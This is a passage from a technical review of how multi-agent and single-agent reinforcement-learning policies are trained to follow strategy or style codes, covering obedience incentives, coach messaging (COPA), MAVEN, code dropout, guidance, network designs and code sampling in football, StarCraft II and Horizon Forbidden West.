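Suppose a player gains 0.05 for itself by departing from the command, perhaps because it earns a reward for scoring that it would miss by staying back. If the designer pays each player a bonus b for its own obedience, obeying pays when b > 0.05. If the designer instead averages obedience over the five players and pays everyone according to the average, a player who departs loses only a fifth of the bonus. Obeying then pays only if

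b/5 > 0.05, which means b > 0.25.

With a bonus of 0.15, the rewards are as follows.

| | Each player who departs | Each player who obeys |
|---|---|---|
| All five obey | – | 0.15 |
| One departs | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| All five depart | 0.05 | – |

The five players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by departing from the assigned strategy, whatever the others do, but if all five depart, they earn a third of what they would have earned by obeying.

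The argument is weaker if all five players use the same network, as teams often do. An update that makes one player more likely to depart then does the same to the other four, so a network that departs loses the whole bonus rather than a fifth of it. If each player departs with probability p, its expected reward is 0.05p + b(1 − p), which falls as p rises whenever b > 0.05.

But training does not always account for this. If the algorithm evaluates each player's action only by that player's own reward, departing still appears to gain 0.05 and lose b/5. With a bonus of 0.15, each update then makes all five players more likely to depart, which leaves them all worse off. Evaluating every action by the team's average reward solves this. The network can also learn to disobey in one position only if it receives a label for the player it is controlling.

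If the 0.05 is a rise in the team's chance of winning, and everyone receives the same reward, there is no dilemma. If the gains add up, five departures raise the chance of winning by 0.25, so the whole team earns more by disobeying whenever the averaged bonus is below 0.25, whether or not the agents share a network.

An experiment without strategy codes supports the shared-network argument but also shows its limits. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, each learning from its own payoff. The agents cooperated much more when all 900 used one network than when ten random groups each had their own. In the grouped version, about nine in ten neighbours used a different network, so an update rarely changed an agent and its neighbours together.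 But even with one network, cooperation fell as the agents explored more and as the payoffs favoured defection more. When the researchers replaced the grid with a "small-world" pattern of connections, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

### A coach who sees everything

Liu and colleagues' system, COPA, has a coach that sees the whole game and players that see only what is near them. Every T steps, the coach can send each player its own strategy vector. The player acts on its latest vector and its own observations until the next vector arrives. The coach is a neural network that learns together with the players by reinforcement learning from a single team reward.

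To stop players from ignoring their vectors, Liu and colleagues add a mutual-information term like the one in the last section. They apply it to each player separately, using what that player sees and does before the next message, so a player cannot rely on its teammates to make its vector recognisable.

The coach also has a rule for saving messages. It works out a new vector for each player every T steps, but sends it only if its distance from the player's old vector is at least a threshold β. Liu and colleagues prove that, if every player's vector stays within β of the one the coach would now choose, the team's value falls short of the best possible by at most

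2(nηβ + κ) / (1 − γ)

Here n is the number of players, η limits how much the team's value can change when one player's vector changes by one unit, and κ is the error in the learned values. With five players, η = 0.01, β = 3, κ = 0 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 30. The bound grows with the number of players because more of them may be acting on old vectors.

The main test was a resource-collection game on a map 1.8 units wide. Players could see only 0.2 units around them, and they differed in speed and in how well they collected each of three resources. The team received a reward of up to 9 for collecting a resource, 1 for bringing it home and 4 for catching an invader, and lost 4 if an invader reached home. Liu and colleagues trained teams of two to four players, then tested them without further training on larger teams and on teams whose size changed during play. The main baseline, A-QMIX,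 trains a team without a coach.

| Method | Reward, five players | Reward, two to six players | How often players get global information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 115.3 | 71.6 | – |
| A-QMIX | 96.9 | 66.2 | Never |
| A-QMIX, full view every fourth step | 93.1 | 68.9 | 25% |
| A-QMIX, full view at every step | 157.4 | 114.3 | 100% |
| COPA, all messages sent | 175.6 | 124.9 | 25% |
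| COPA, β = 3 | 168.8 | 120.0 | 13% |
| COPA, β = 5 | 149.3 | 104.7 | 8% |
| COPA, β = 8 | 109.4 | 80.6 | 4% |

With five players, skipping about half of the coach's messages reduced the reward by only 4%. A message every four steps worked better than one every two, which Liu and colleagues attribute to more consistent behaviour. The team coached with COPA beat a team whose players could always see the whole map, so extra information alone does not explain the coach's advantage. In training, COPA did better than the full-view team only with the mutual-information term, and about as well without it.

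In a second game, robots put out fires on a 10 × 10 grid of buildings. COPA beat all the baselines even when it sent messages only 15% of the time. In a StarCraft II task with teams of three to eight units, it won 26% of battles, against 13% for REFIL, a related method without a coach, and 22% for REFIL with a full view every fourth step. When COPA sent messages only 4% of the time, it won 14% of battles, barely more than REFIL without the full view, though Liu and colleagues describe its performance as still strong.

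These results show that separate codes help a team to coordinate, but they are little evidence of whether players would follow instructions that lower their reward. The coach learns to send vectors that raise the team's reward, so the players have no general reason to ignore them, but a human coach may order a strategy that loses games. The experiments also measure reward and wins, not how closely each player follows its vector.

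### One plan for the whole episode

To improve exploration, *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives the whole team one shared code and keeps it for the entire episode. If a new plan works only when two players try it together, and each tries it independently 10% of the time, they try it together only 1% of the time. A shared code lets them switch together and stick to the plan long enough to see whether it works.

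In MAVEN, a separate policy looks at the initial state of each episode and chooses one of 16 codes. All players use the same network, with a label to tell them apart, and learn from the team's reward through reinforcement learning. In a ten-step game for two players, the earlier method QMIX got stuck on a plan worth 10, while MAVEN found the best plan, worth 13 (medians over 20 runs). MAVEN also did substantially better than the alternatives on two of the hardest StarCraft II maps, but about as well as QMIX on easier ones.

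In another StarCraft II test, two marines could reach an enemy through a short corridor or a long one. Mahajan and colleagues closed the short corridor halfway through training. QMIX did not recover, but MAVEN quickly switched to the long corridor. The researchers say MAVEN had associated that corridor with one of its codes.

A mutual-information term rewards the team for behaving differently under different codes. Mahajan and colleagues point out that without it, every code could lead to the same joint behaviour, which would be conditioning neglect by the whole team. When codes were drawn uniformly at random, removing the term reduced performance on a corridor map. This suggests that distinct behaviours helped, although the test did not measure how distinct they were.

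Unlike COPA's classifier, MAVEN's takes the whole team's behaviour as input. One player could therefore make all 16 codes recognisable by moving differently under each, even if the other players ignored the codes. The mutual-information term would then give those players no further reason to respond.

### When teammates hold different codes

A late or lost message can leave one player following the old plan while the others follow the new one. The result can be worse than either plan. Mahajan and colleagues use a game in which two players earn 10.4 if both choose action A and 10 if both choose B, but nothing if one chooses A and the other B. Suppose both are playing B, and a coach orders A by sending each a separate message. If each message arrives with a probability of 95%, the expected payoff is

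0.9025 × 10.4 + 0.095 × 0 + 0.0025 × 10 = 9.41

which is less than the 10 they would earn if the coach sent nothing. The order is worth sending only if each message has a better than 98% chance of arriving. In a team of five, a 95% chance for each message means that all five arrive only 77% of the time.

COPA's rule for sending fewer messages could make a lost message more harmful. The coach may compare each new vector with the last one it sent, even if that one never reached the player. If so, it sends nothing more while the plan stays much the same, and the player continues with the wrong vector. The bound above does not cover this case because the player's vector may be further than β from the right one. The coach could ask players to confirm each message, or resend the current vector now and then.

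Players may also lack practice with mixed codes. If training always gives all five the same code, a player that presses while a teammate follows "defend deep" is in an unfamiliar situation, however often it has seen its own code. Drawing each player's code independently would give the team this practice, but training would have to cover many more combinations.

*Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara, 2026) uses a game where players collect objects on a grid. Each player's code is a map of the region where it should work, which may be the whole grid or its left, right, upper or lower half. A second map adds up its teammates' regions. With five codes, there are 625 combinations for four players and 390,625 for eight. To have a 99% chance of meeting every combination, a team of four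 needs 6,894 training episodes and a team of eight needs 6.8 million.

To avoid this, they copied one player's network from a trained team of four to every player in teams of three, four and five. Compared with players trained individually for the same team size, the copies earned 7% less reward in teams of four and 4% less in teams of five. In teams of three the copies earned 13% more, but their network had trained for 30,000 episodes, while the individual players had trained for 10,000. The second map would not solve the problem of lost messages, because it would show what the coach ordered, not what each teammate received.

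### One player who ignores the code

If four players follow an order perfectly and one ignores it, the team's average adherence is 0.8, the same as if each of the five had scored 0.8. Averaged match statistics can also hide differences between players. Four defenders 10 metres from their own goal and a striker 40 metres away have an average distance of 16 metres, as do five players who all stand at 16. Sun and colleagues found that statistics for their five-a-side team changed smoothly, almost in a straight line, as they increased each of four style settings. This is good evidence that the team as a whole responds to its code, but not that every player does.

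A team may earn the most reward when exactly one player disobeys. Suppose the team is told to defend deep, and all players share a reward for winning plus a bonus of 0.20 times the team's average adherence. Each player who stays forward lowers the bonus by 0.04. If the first raises the chance of winning by 0.05 and the second adds only 0.02, the best plan is to leave one player forward. Even a shared network can learn this plan if it is given player labels.

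Takahagi and colleagues come closer to testing each player by mapping where each one collected objects. In one example, they left one player free to work anywhere and sent the rest to the left half. The free player mostly covered the right half, which would otherwise have had few collectors. On the left, individually trained players tended to specialise in separate patches, while the copies spread out evenly. A team total would not show these differences. However, the maps come from single representative runs, and a player earns nothing for objects outside its region, so the players had little reason to disobey.

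Even a player's own statistics can mislead, because its teammates' obedience changes what it sees. Suppose one footballer ignores the code and always stays near the ball. When the other four obey a code to defend deep, play moves towards their own goal and the fifth player follows the ball back, so it seems to obey too. The earlier test, which changes only the code, avoids this problem. Running it on each player and reporting the lowest adherence score as well as the average would reveal a player that ignores the code.

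## Do code dropout and network design keep the code in use?

Code dropout replaces the code with the default code in a random share of training, so that one network learns both to follow a specified strategy and to play without one. Neither dropout nor a change to the network's structure gives the policy an incentive to follow the code. Dropout does let a user amplify whatever effect the code already has, and a structural change can make a code easier to learn.

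### Training with a blank code

Vinyals and colleagues set z to zero in 10% of AlphaStar's imitation training. During reinforcement learning, they trained agents either with a z or without one. Capobianco and colleagues trained a single agent for Horizon Forbidden West entirely by reinforcement learning, and set all 18 style weights to zero in 3% of episodes. Neither paper reports results for other rates.

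The kind of training determines what the network learns under a blank code. In imitation, the best prediction without the code is an average over the recorded players, like the average policy π̄ defined earlier. In the earlier pressing example, that average policy presses with probability 0.5, which matches neither strategy. In reinforcement learning, if the task reward is the only reward under the blank code, the network learns whichever strategy wins most often.

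Code dropout trains the policy on a blank code, a row of zeros, which can then be used when the user has no preference or an instruction fails to arrive. Without dropout, the blank code could be out of distribution, making the policy's behaviour unpredictable. The blank code also provides a baseline for the earlier test that changes only the code. Both outputs come from the same network, so separate training runs cannot explain a difference between them.

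The fallback is safe only in situations where the policy has been trained with it. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained a network to drive by imitation, with a default command for when the driver gave no specific order. According to *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019), the default was to stay in lane, and the commands to turn or go straight came as the car approached an intersection. If one of those commands failed to arrive, the car would have to cross the intersection under the default, which had been used mostly elsewhere in training. Random dropout would have blanked the command at some intersections too, so the network would have been trained with the fallback there.

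Dropout does not reward obedience. If d is the share of imitation examples with a blank code, a network that makes full use of the code has an average loss lower than one that ignores it by

(1 − d) × I(A; Z | S)

In the pressing example, the mutual information was 0.28 bits, so 10% dropout slightly weakens the incentive to use the code, cutting the benefit to 0.25 bits. In reinforcement learning with only a task reward, the blank code is just another code, so the earlier proof still applies.

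### Exaggerating the effect of the code

With both kinds of play in one network, a user can contrast them at run time. The technique comes from image generation, where researchers call it classifier-free guidance. When the blank policy is the average above, Bayes' rule gives

π(a | s, z) / π(a | s) = p(z | s, a) / p(z | s)

The right-hand side measures how much an action raises the probability that the player is following z. It contains the probability that a classifier would estimate, but the two policies supply the ratio without one. Guidance raises this ratio to a power w and multiplies it by the blank policy. In logarithms,

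log π_w(a | s, z) = log π(a | s) + w [ log π(a | s, z) − log π(a | s) ] + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting w = 0 gives free play, w = 1 gives the ordinary response to the code, and a larger w exaggerates that response. In reinforcement learning the blank policy need not be an average, so the link with a classifier may fail, but the formula still works as a contrast. Some papers, including *ACG* (2025), count from the ordinary response, so their strength of 1 means w = 2 here.

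Suppose a player presses with probability 0.2 under the blank code and 0.4 under the code for pressing, and otherwise drops back. At w = 2, pressing gets a score of 0.2 × (0.4/0.2)² = 0.8, and dropping back gets 0.8 × (0.6/0.8)² = 0.45. The probability of pressing is its score divided by the sum of the two, 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. It rises to 0.83 at w = 3 and 0.97 at w = 5. *CODA* (2026), which uses guidance to generate training data for teams, notes that greater adherence reduces diversity. In this example, the loss of diversity means an opponent could soon predict what the player will do.

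Guidance can strengthen a policy's partial response to its code, but if the policy ignores the code completely, the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is zero, and no value of w has any effect. If the code raises the probability of pressing only from 0.20 to 0.21, reaching 0.64 takes a w of about 32, which also greatly amplifies any accidental difference between the two outputs.

It can also make rare actions common. Suppose a goalkeeper runs forward to join the attack with a probability of 0.1% by default and 2% under "all-out attack". Setting w = 3 cubes the ratio of these probabilities, from 20 to 8,000, so the goalkeeper runs forward 89% of the time, even though both versions of the policy almost always keep the goalkeeper back.

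The effects also accumulate over a match. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers robot policies towards people's preferences, writes the same rule for whole trajectories but calls that version idealised, because in practice guidance acts inside the policy that generates the actions. A team guided at every decision may reach positions that neither free nor commanded play would have produced and that it has never practised.

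### Tests on robots and in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work on guidance for control policies concerns robots given written instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies guidance to vision-language-action models that follow the scene and neglect the instruction. The paper gets its baseline without the instruction in two ways. Leaving out the instruction at run time needs no further training, but the model may never have been trained without one. According to the paper, a second model trained on images alone gives a cleaner baseline, but it has to be trained separately.

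*Habilis-β* (2026), another robot model, replaces the instruction with a learned blank in some of its training. Strong guidance can make the robot move too aggressively, so the model shrinks the guided output to the size of the ordinary one. This keeps the change in direction but removes the excess force.

Guidance also needs a policy that assigns probabilities to different actions. If a footballer can pass an opponent on the left or the right, a policy that predicts only the average movement sends the player into the opponent, and shifting the average does not choose a side. For this reason, *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) does not apply guidance to policies that predict an average. Where it does apply guidance, training blanks the instruction, the camera images and the robot's own position together in 10% of examples. Guidance then exaggerates the policy's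 response to the images and position as well as to the instruction.

The closest test in reinforcement learning has the same limitation. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) added guidance to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, for single agents. Its dropout blanked the state, so w controls how strongly the agent responds to its situation. With 10% dropout, a larger w at test time improved results on two simple tasks with discrete actions, especially early in training. On six simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, most results were best with w between 1 and 1.05, and larger values often made them worse.

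They then trained without dropout, with w fixed at 1.1. The table shows these agents' average return at different test-time values of w. CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has a maximum return of 500. The other two tasks involve simulated running and walking robots.

| Agent | CartPole, 100,000 steps | HalfCheetah, 1 million steps | Walker2d, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
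| Ordinary PPO | 271 | 1,847 | 3,056 |
| Guided, w = 1 | 338 | 2,220 | 2,296 |
| Guided, w = 1.2 | – | 2,108 | 3,509 |
| Guided, w = 1.5 | 386 | 1,650 | 2,254 |
| Guided, w = 20 | 459 | – | – |

On Walker2d, much of the improvement from w = 1 to w = 1.2 only makes up the agent's earlier shortfall against ordinary PPO. The averages cover only five training runs, and the 95% intervals for PPO and the best guided agent overlap widely. The CartPole result may simply reflect guidance making the agent less random. If the blank policy gives two actions equal probability and the ordinary policy gives one of them 60%, w = 20 raises that 60% to more than 99.9%. PPO might do equally well if it always took its most likely action, but the published results don't include that control.

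Qi and colleagues conclude that dropout is unstable in continuous control and that training with a larger w is more reliable. But they removed dropout and raised w at the same time, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the dropout rate. Their alternative also roughly doubles the computation, because every update must evaluate both the ordinary and the blank policy.

No known experiment varies the dropout rate for strategy codes in reinforcement learning or applies guidance to such codes. Results from blanking the state are a poor substitute, because a stronger response to the state often means better play, while a stronger response to an instruction to play a weak strategy would probably lose more games.

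### A separate branch for each command

Codevilla and colleagues studied two ways of putting a command into their driving network. One is a plain input, which joins the command to the features from the camera image and the car's speed. They warn that nothing forces the network to take this input into account, and that performance can suffer in practice. The alternative is a branched network:

F(image, speed, cⁱ) = Aⁱ( J(image, speed) )

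The shared layers J process the image and speed, and the command cⁱ selects one output branch, Aⁱ. The right-turn branch therefore learned only from drivers who were turning right, and it would have had a large loss if it had copied the left-turn branch. Each training batch contained equal numbers of examples for every command.

Branching helps with the weak learning signal described earlier, since the code no longer has to influence the network's output through a few small weights. But the differences between the branches come from the demonstrations. If a designer gave the football team a branch for each order and rewarded only wins, every branch could learn strategy A.

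*Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes branching as effectively training a separate network for each command after the shared layers. With ten equally common commands, each branch learns from a tenth of the data. There is also no branch for a command halfway between two others, whereas a plain input accepts any value.

### Scaling features by the code

A code can instead rescale the features inside the network, which are the numbers that each hidden layer computes. If h is a layer's list of features, the next layer receives

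h′ = g(z) × h + b(z)

where learned functions g and b supply a multiplier and an offset for each feature. Suppose one feature measures how close the ball is. With a multiplier of 1 under "press", a player runs towards a nearby ball, and with a multiplier of −1 under "drop back", the same player runs away from it. An offset alone would shift the response by the same amount wherever the ball was. A network with a plain input can learn this reversal too, but it has to build it from combinations of features in later layers.

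With scaling, the network can still ignore the code by learning a multiplier of 1 and an offset of 0 for every z. We found no comparison of scaling with a plain input for strategy codes. A plain input can be enough when the reward depends on the code, as with the Horizon agent, which receives its style weights this way.

### A separate critic for each style

A policy can also learn to ignore the code because of the value function, or critic, which many algorithms use to evaluate the policy's actions. Suppose an attacking position is worth 10 under the code for attack and 2 under the code for defence, and a defensive position is worth 2 and 10. A single critic that has not yet learned to use the code will value both positions at 6. If the algorithm relies on those estimates, training will not teach the policy to choose different positions under different codes.

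In *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, Mysore, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained one policy by reinforcement learning with a separate critic for each style, so no critic has to tell the styles apart and learning the values for one style does not disturb the values for another. They report that this method performed up to 56% better than single-critic baselines and learned some styles where a single critic may fail altogether. In an experimental build of the fighting game UFC, it produced policies that moved smoothly between several fighting styles.

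The policy itself remains shared, so it could still neglect its code. The critics also need rewards that differ between styles.

*Multi-Critic Learning for Whole-Body End-Effector Twist Tracking* uses several critics to train a robot that must both move around and control an arm. These goals conflict because efficient movement favours a level body, but tilting the body can extend the arm's reach.

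### The cost of more codes

The estimates below show how many weights each design would add for 18 styles, based on the network from Horizon Forbidden West. Its policy and critic each have four hidden layers, with 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 and 512 features, connected by about 11 million weights. Capobianco and colleagues used only the plain input.

| Design | Added weights |
|---|---|
| Plain input to the policy | 0.07 million |
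| Scaling every hidden feature of the policy | 0.28 million |
| A separate last hidden layer for each style | 8.9 million |
| A separate critic for each style | At least 187 million |

The extra critics use no compute or memory during play, because the agent needs its critic only in training. A branched policy has to store every branch but runs only one at a time.

The difference is much larger if users can combine styles. Eighteen on-or-off styles give 262,144 combinations. A plain input or feature scaling accepts all of them without extra weights, though the policy may play unfamiliar combinations badly. A separate branch or critic for each combination would be impractical. AlphaStar's critics avoid this problem because each is assigned to a type of reward instead of a strategy. Every critic receives the code z as an input, so the number of critics does not grow with the number of strategies,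 but each critic must still learn to use the code.

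## Which codes should be sampled in training, and in what order?

A plain input lets a network accept every combination of 18 styles, but it learns only from the codes it receives in training. The designer chooses these codes through the distribution p(z). A code that comes up in 5% of episodes has 5% of the weight in the objective J.

The simplest method draws every weight independently and uniformly from its range. In Horizon Forbidden West, this would mostly produce contradictory requests. An average draw would set about eight of the 18 weights above half their maximum, including two or three of the six weapon weights. The agent cannot satisfy all of these, because damage dealt with one weapon leaves less for the others to deal.

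Many of these requests would also have the same best response. The maximum bonus per point of damage is 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster, 7.5 for the Sun Scourge bow and 0.3 for the Skykiller. In about 71% of independent draws, the Boltblaster's weight would be above 7.5, so its bonus would exceed that of any other weapon. Bonuses for elemental damage would sometimes change the choice, but an agent could often do well by firing the Boltblaster and ignoring the other five weapon weights. The sampling would then encourage the agent to neglect those weights, even though the reward depends on them.

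A request for one style alone would almost never occur, because the other 17 weights would all have to fall close to zero. If "close" means within an interval covering a tenth of the range, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

### A football team with ten style parameters

Sun and colleagues had a similar problem with their five-a-side football team. Their system, Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies (LCDSP), uses one policy for the four outfield players, and the game's built-in program controls the goalkeeper. The team trained first against a built-in opponent and then against versions of itself.

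LCDSP's code has ten style parameters. Eight run from 0 to 1 and set the rewards for winning, scoring, not conceding, holding the ball, gaining possession, passing, spacing and formation. The other two let the user switch types of shot and movement on or off. A generator draws the whole code before each match, and all players share the rewards. LCDSP has no fixed task reward, because winning has its own parameter. A coach can lower the reward for winning so that it need not work against a style that loses matches.

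A separate module, the style interpreter, translates instructions into parameters. A small language model with fixed weights encodes the instruction, and a trained layer turns the result into a first estimate Y for each parameter. The same language model also encodes a description of the behaviour that the parameter controls. From this, another small network produces a multiplier and an offset:

parameter = multiplier × Y + offset

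The interpreter takes about 0.09 seconds per instruction. Its average error on instructions held back from training was 0.671, compared with 0.751 to 0.992 for three earlier designs. Always guessing 0.5 for a parameter between 0 and 1 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the reported errors must use some other scale. Readers can use them to rank the designs, but not to tell how far a typical setting is from its label.

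Sun and colleagues tested six tactics against opponents with random codes, using 30 instructions per tactic and ten matches per instruction. The table compares the typical settings in their labelled instructions with the team's play.

| Tactic | Typical settings | Effect in matches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive Attack | Winning, scoring and formation slightly above 0.5 | More goals and shots than Balanced Play |
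| All-out Attack | Higher winning and scoring, less weight on not conceding | More goals and shots than Balanced Play, but also more conceded, fewer draws and a lower win rate |
| Balanced Play | Everything near 0.5 | The basis for comparison |
| Counter Attack | More weight on not conceding, deepest formation | Deeper play, a larger gap between defenders and forwards, more draws |
| Park the Bus | Very low winning and scoring, very high not conceding | Compact spacing and a very high share of draws |
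| Tiki-Taka | Highest possession and passing | Most possession and most passes, with players close together |

The team had trained only on draws of the ten parameters, not on these tactics themselves. The results fit what a coach would expect from each tactic's name. Sun and colleagues also tried three general-purpose language models in place of their interpreter. Their own interpreter produced play closer to the requested styles but won less often than most of the alternatives.

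Another test by Sun and colleagues shows how the parameters interfere with one another. They set one parameter to 0 or 1, left the other continuous parameters at 0.5, and ran 1,000 matches for each setting.

| Setting | Win rate | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not conceding, 0 | 22% | 1.9 | 10.9 | 132 |
| Not conceding, 1 | 54% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 125 |
| Passing, 0 | 50% | 2.6 | 1.5 | 131 |
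| Passing, 1 | 47% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 150 |
| Spacing, 0 (close together) | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 163 |
| Spacing, 1 (far apart) | 33% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 118 |
| Formation, 0 (deep) | 28% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 115 |
| Formation, 1 (far forward) | 31% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 116 |

Moving the players closer together produces more passes than rewarding passes does, so a request for both wide spacing and many passes sets conflicting goals. Sampling each parameter independently often produces such requests, and rarely produces settings close to those of any particular tactic. If training draws the eight continuous parameters uniformly, the chance that all eight fall within 0.1 of a given tactic's settings is at most about 1 in 390,000. The team can play these tactics only because it generalises from other settings.

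### Giving more practice to decisive codes

To train more efficiently, Sun and colleagues sample some parameter values more often than others. For each value v of parameter i, they calculate H_i(v), the average entropy of the players' actions when the parameter has that value. The average covers many match situations and many settings of the other parameters. They then draw values with probability

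P_i(v) ∝ exp( −H_i(v) )

Entropy is low when the policy strongly prefers one action. Suppose the entropies, using natural logarithms, are 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0 when the scoring parameter is 0, 0.5 and 1. Training would then draw these parameter values 21%, 32% and 47% of the time.

They compared this method with uniform sampling and with LSDR, an earlier method that gives the policy more practice on codes where it already earns high returns.

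| Sampling method | Expected utility | Largest loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.81 | 4.13 | 1029 |
| LSDR | 1.87 | 4.08 | 1048 |
| Favouring low entropy | 3.50 | 2.44 | 1142 |

Expected utility is the average return over codes. The largest loss is the biggest shortfall against a reference policy under any code, so lower is better. The rating is Elo, calculated from matches in which both sides play random styles. A 113-point lead means an expected score of about 66%, counting a draw as half a win.

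The difference in expected utility is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not say which distribution of codes they averaged over. The new method samples high values of the scoring parameter more often, and these values offer more reward for the same goals. If each method was scored on its own training distribution, part of the increase from 1.81 to 3.50 could come from sampling codes that offer more reward. The rating is more convincing because it uses random styles, which make it harder for a method to benefit from the codes it samples most. All three measures describe training efficiency, so they do not show whether uniform sampling would match the new method with more training.

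### Does low entropy mean that codes are distinct?

Sun and colleagues say that their method uses entropy to favour codes expected to produce more distinct behaviour, but entropy measures how decisive the policy is under one code, not how much its behaviour differs between codes. Suppose a parameter has four values, under which a player presses with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.8 and 0.2. The formula gives the first two values about 30% of the training each, even though they produce the same behaviour, and the other two about 20% each.

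The mutual information from earlier is H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z), and the sampling rule uses only the second term, the entropy of the actions once the code is known. Lowering this entropy makes the codes more distinct only if H(A | S), the variety of actions across all codes, does not fall by as much. If the policy ignores a parameter completely, every value of that parameter has the same entropy, so the rule reverts to uniform sampling and cannot correct the problem.

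Hard codes may also get too little practice. Practice tends to make a policy more decisive, which lowers the entropy and brings still more practice. Sun and colleagues argue that a code whose entropy does not fall during training may struggle to form an effective style, but it may just need more time or call for varied play. They note that holding the ball allows many different actions, while scoring requires precise ones. Their formula uses only the current level of entropy. A rule based on how fast entropy falls would at least separate a varied style from one that is not improving.

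The formula limits the imbalance within each parameter. With 19 possible actions, entropy cannot exceed ln 19, so training can draw one value of a parameter at most 19 times as often as another. But small preferences multiply across parameters. If the entropy gap is 0.5 on each of ten parameters, training draws all ten favoured values together about 150 times as often as all ten unfavoured ones.

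In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the method gave more practice to high values for scoring, formation and not conceding, which they describe as victory-oriented. It would only partly favour "park the bus", which needs a high value for not conceding but a low one for scoring. The largest loss fell from 4.13 to 2.44, which suggests that the worst result for any code was better than under uniform sampling. But the reference policy was their own final model, so the comparison would show little loss for any code that model had also learned badly.

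The method seems to have made styles more distinct. Raising four of the parameters from 0 to 1 changed the match statistics over a wider range than with either alternative. After 3,000 rounds of training, three tactics were also easier to tell apart than with uniform sampling. The reason may differ from the one Sun and colleagues give. Extra practice at winning could have taught the team to pass and position itself better, which helps with every style. One could test this by sampling values by how much their action distributions differ from one another and comparing the result with the entropy rule.

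### One style at a time, at random strength

Capobianco and colleagues sampled codes from a fixed distribution to train their single agent in Horizon Forbidden West. In 87% of episodes, one randomly chosen style is active, at a strength drawn uniformly from its range, and the other 17 weights are zero. In another 10%, all the weights are drawn independently, and the remaining 3% use the default code.

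They replaced the main part of this mixture with two alternatives and tested each with five training runs against two of the hardest machines. Performance fell significantly with independent draws. They acknowledge that this comparison favoured their method, because the test requested only one style at a time. An agent trained on mixed requests might have done better if the test had included them.

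The other alternative also activated one style at a time, but always at the strength used in the test. It did worse than random strengths, even though all its practice matched the test and only about a tenth of random draws fall in the top tenth of a style's positive range. Capobianco and colleagues attribute the advantage of random strengths to more diverse training.

A more specific explanation is that weaker requests make the style easier to learn. At full strength, the bonus for spear damage can outweigh the penalty for dying, so the agent may learn reckless attacks that end the fight early. At a lower strength, staying alive matters more, and the agent can learn to fight with the spear without dying. It could then use those skills at full strength. The experiment does not test this explanation, but a designer could test it by training on weak requests first and strong ones later.

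Independent sampling can work when the styles are compatible. Capobianco and colleagues used it for the racing agent in Gran Turismo, where a driver can save tyres and fuel on the same lap. For one version, which learned to drift, they set each of four weights to zero half the time, so a quarter of the episodes had exactly one nonzero weight and over a third had two.

The same idea might suit a larger set of styles. If each of the 18 weights in Horizon had a 1 in 18 chance of being active, 38% of episodes would have one requested style and 19% would have two. The agent would then practise some pairs without facing eight strong requests at once. Some pairs would still conflict, so the designer might want to exclude them.

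### Reusing a step under other codes

With 18 styles, each is the only active style in less than 5% of episodes. Capobianco and colleagues get more from each episode by relabelling, which means reusing a recorded step as training data for other codes. This works because the code changes only the rewards, so a blow with the spear does the same damage under every code.

Suppose the agent deals 40 points of spear damage while following the spear code. The task reward is 0.03 per point, or 1.2 for the blow. The table shows the total reward for the same blow under different codes, excluding any other rewards.

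| Code | Style reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Spear, full strength | 300 | 301.2 |
| Spear, half strength | 150 | 151.2 |
| Traps | 0 | 1.2 |
| Spear discouraged | −15 | −13.8 |

At each training update, the program takes a batch of recorded steps and draws four new codes for each step from the usual distribution. It recomputes the rewards, then trains the policy and value function on all five versions of the step with equal weight. The chance that at least one of a step's codes requests a given style alone rises from about 5% to 22%. The program discards the new versions after the update, so they take no space in the stored data.

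Without relabelling, adherence and win rate dropped significantly. Using one extra code instead of four gave a lower win rate than the full method, but a higher one than using none. More codes make each update slower, and Capobianco and colleagues found four a good compromise. Storing each style's data in a separate table, so that every batch contained a balance of styles, made almost no difference.

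Relabelling may also make the agent less likely to ignore the code. In ordinary data, an agent holding a spear is usually following the spear code, so the code adds almost no information to the state. Relabelling pairs the same state and action with several codes and several rewards, and a value function that ignores the code cannot predict them all. Capobianco and colleagues did not measure this effect separately from the benefit of having more data. Relabelling also pairs codes with states that another style produced, which might help when a user changes the code during a fight.

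The method draws new codes from the same distribution as the original ones, so a combination that is rare in play stays rare in the relabelled data. It also cannot supply experience the agent never had. A recorded spear attack can teach the agent that spear damage earns nothing extra under the traps code, but not how to lure a machine into a trap. Finally, the method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen under a different code. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues use needs fresh data from the current policy under the current code, so their football system could not adopt the method without changes.

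### Adding codes as the agent learns them

A designer can begin with a few codes and add more as the agent masters them. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* with single simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. The codes were latent labels and the reward came from a classifier, as in DIAYN.

In the VALOR method, the classifier receives only the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations from the whole episode. It can therefore recognise a pattern such as moving in a circle, but a robot that holds a different still pose for each code gets no reward for the difference.

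Training starts with a small number of codes, K, all equally likely. Whenever the classifier's probability for the correct code reaches about 0.86, the number grows by the rule

K ← min( int(1.5K + 1), K_max )

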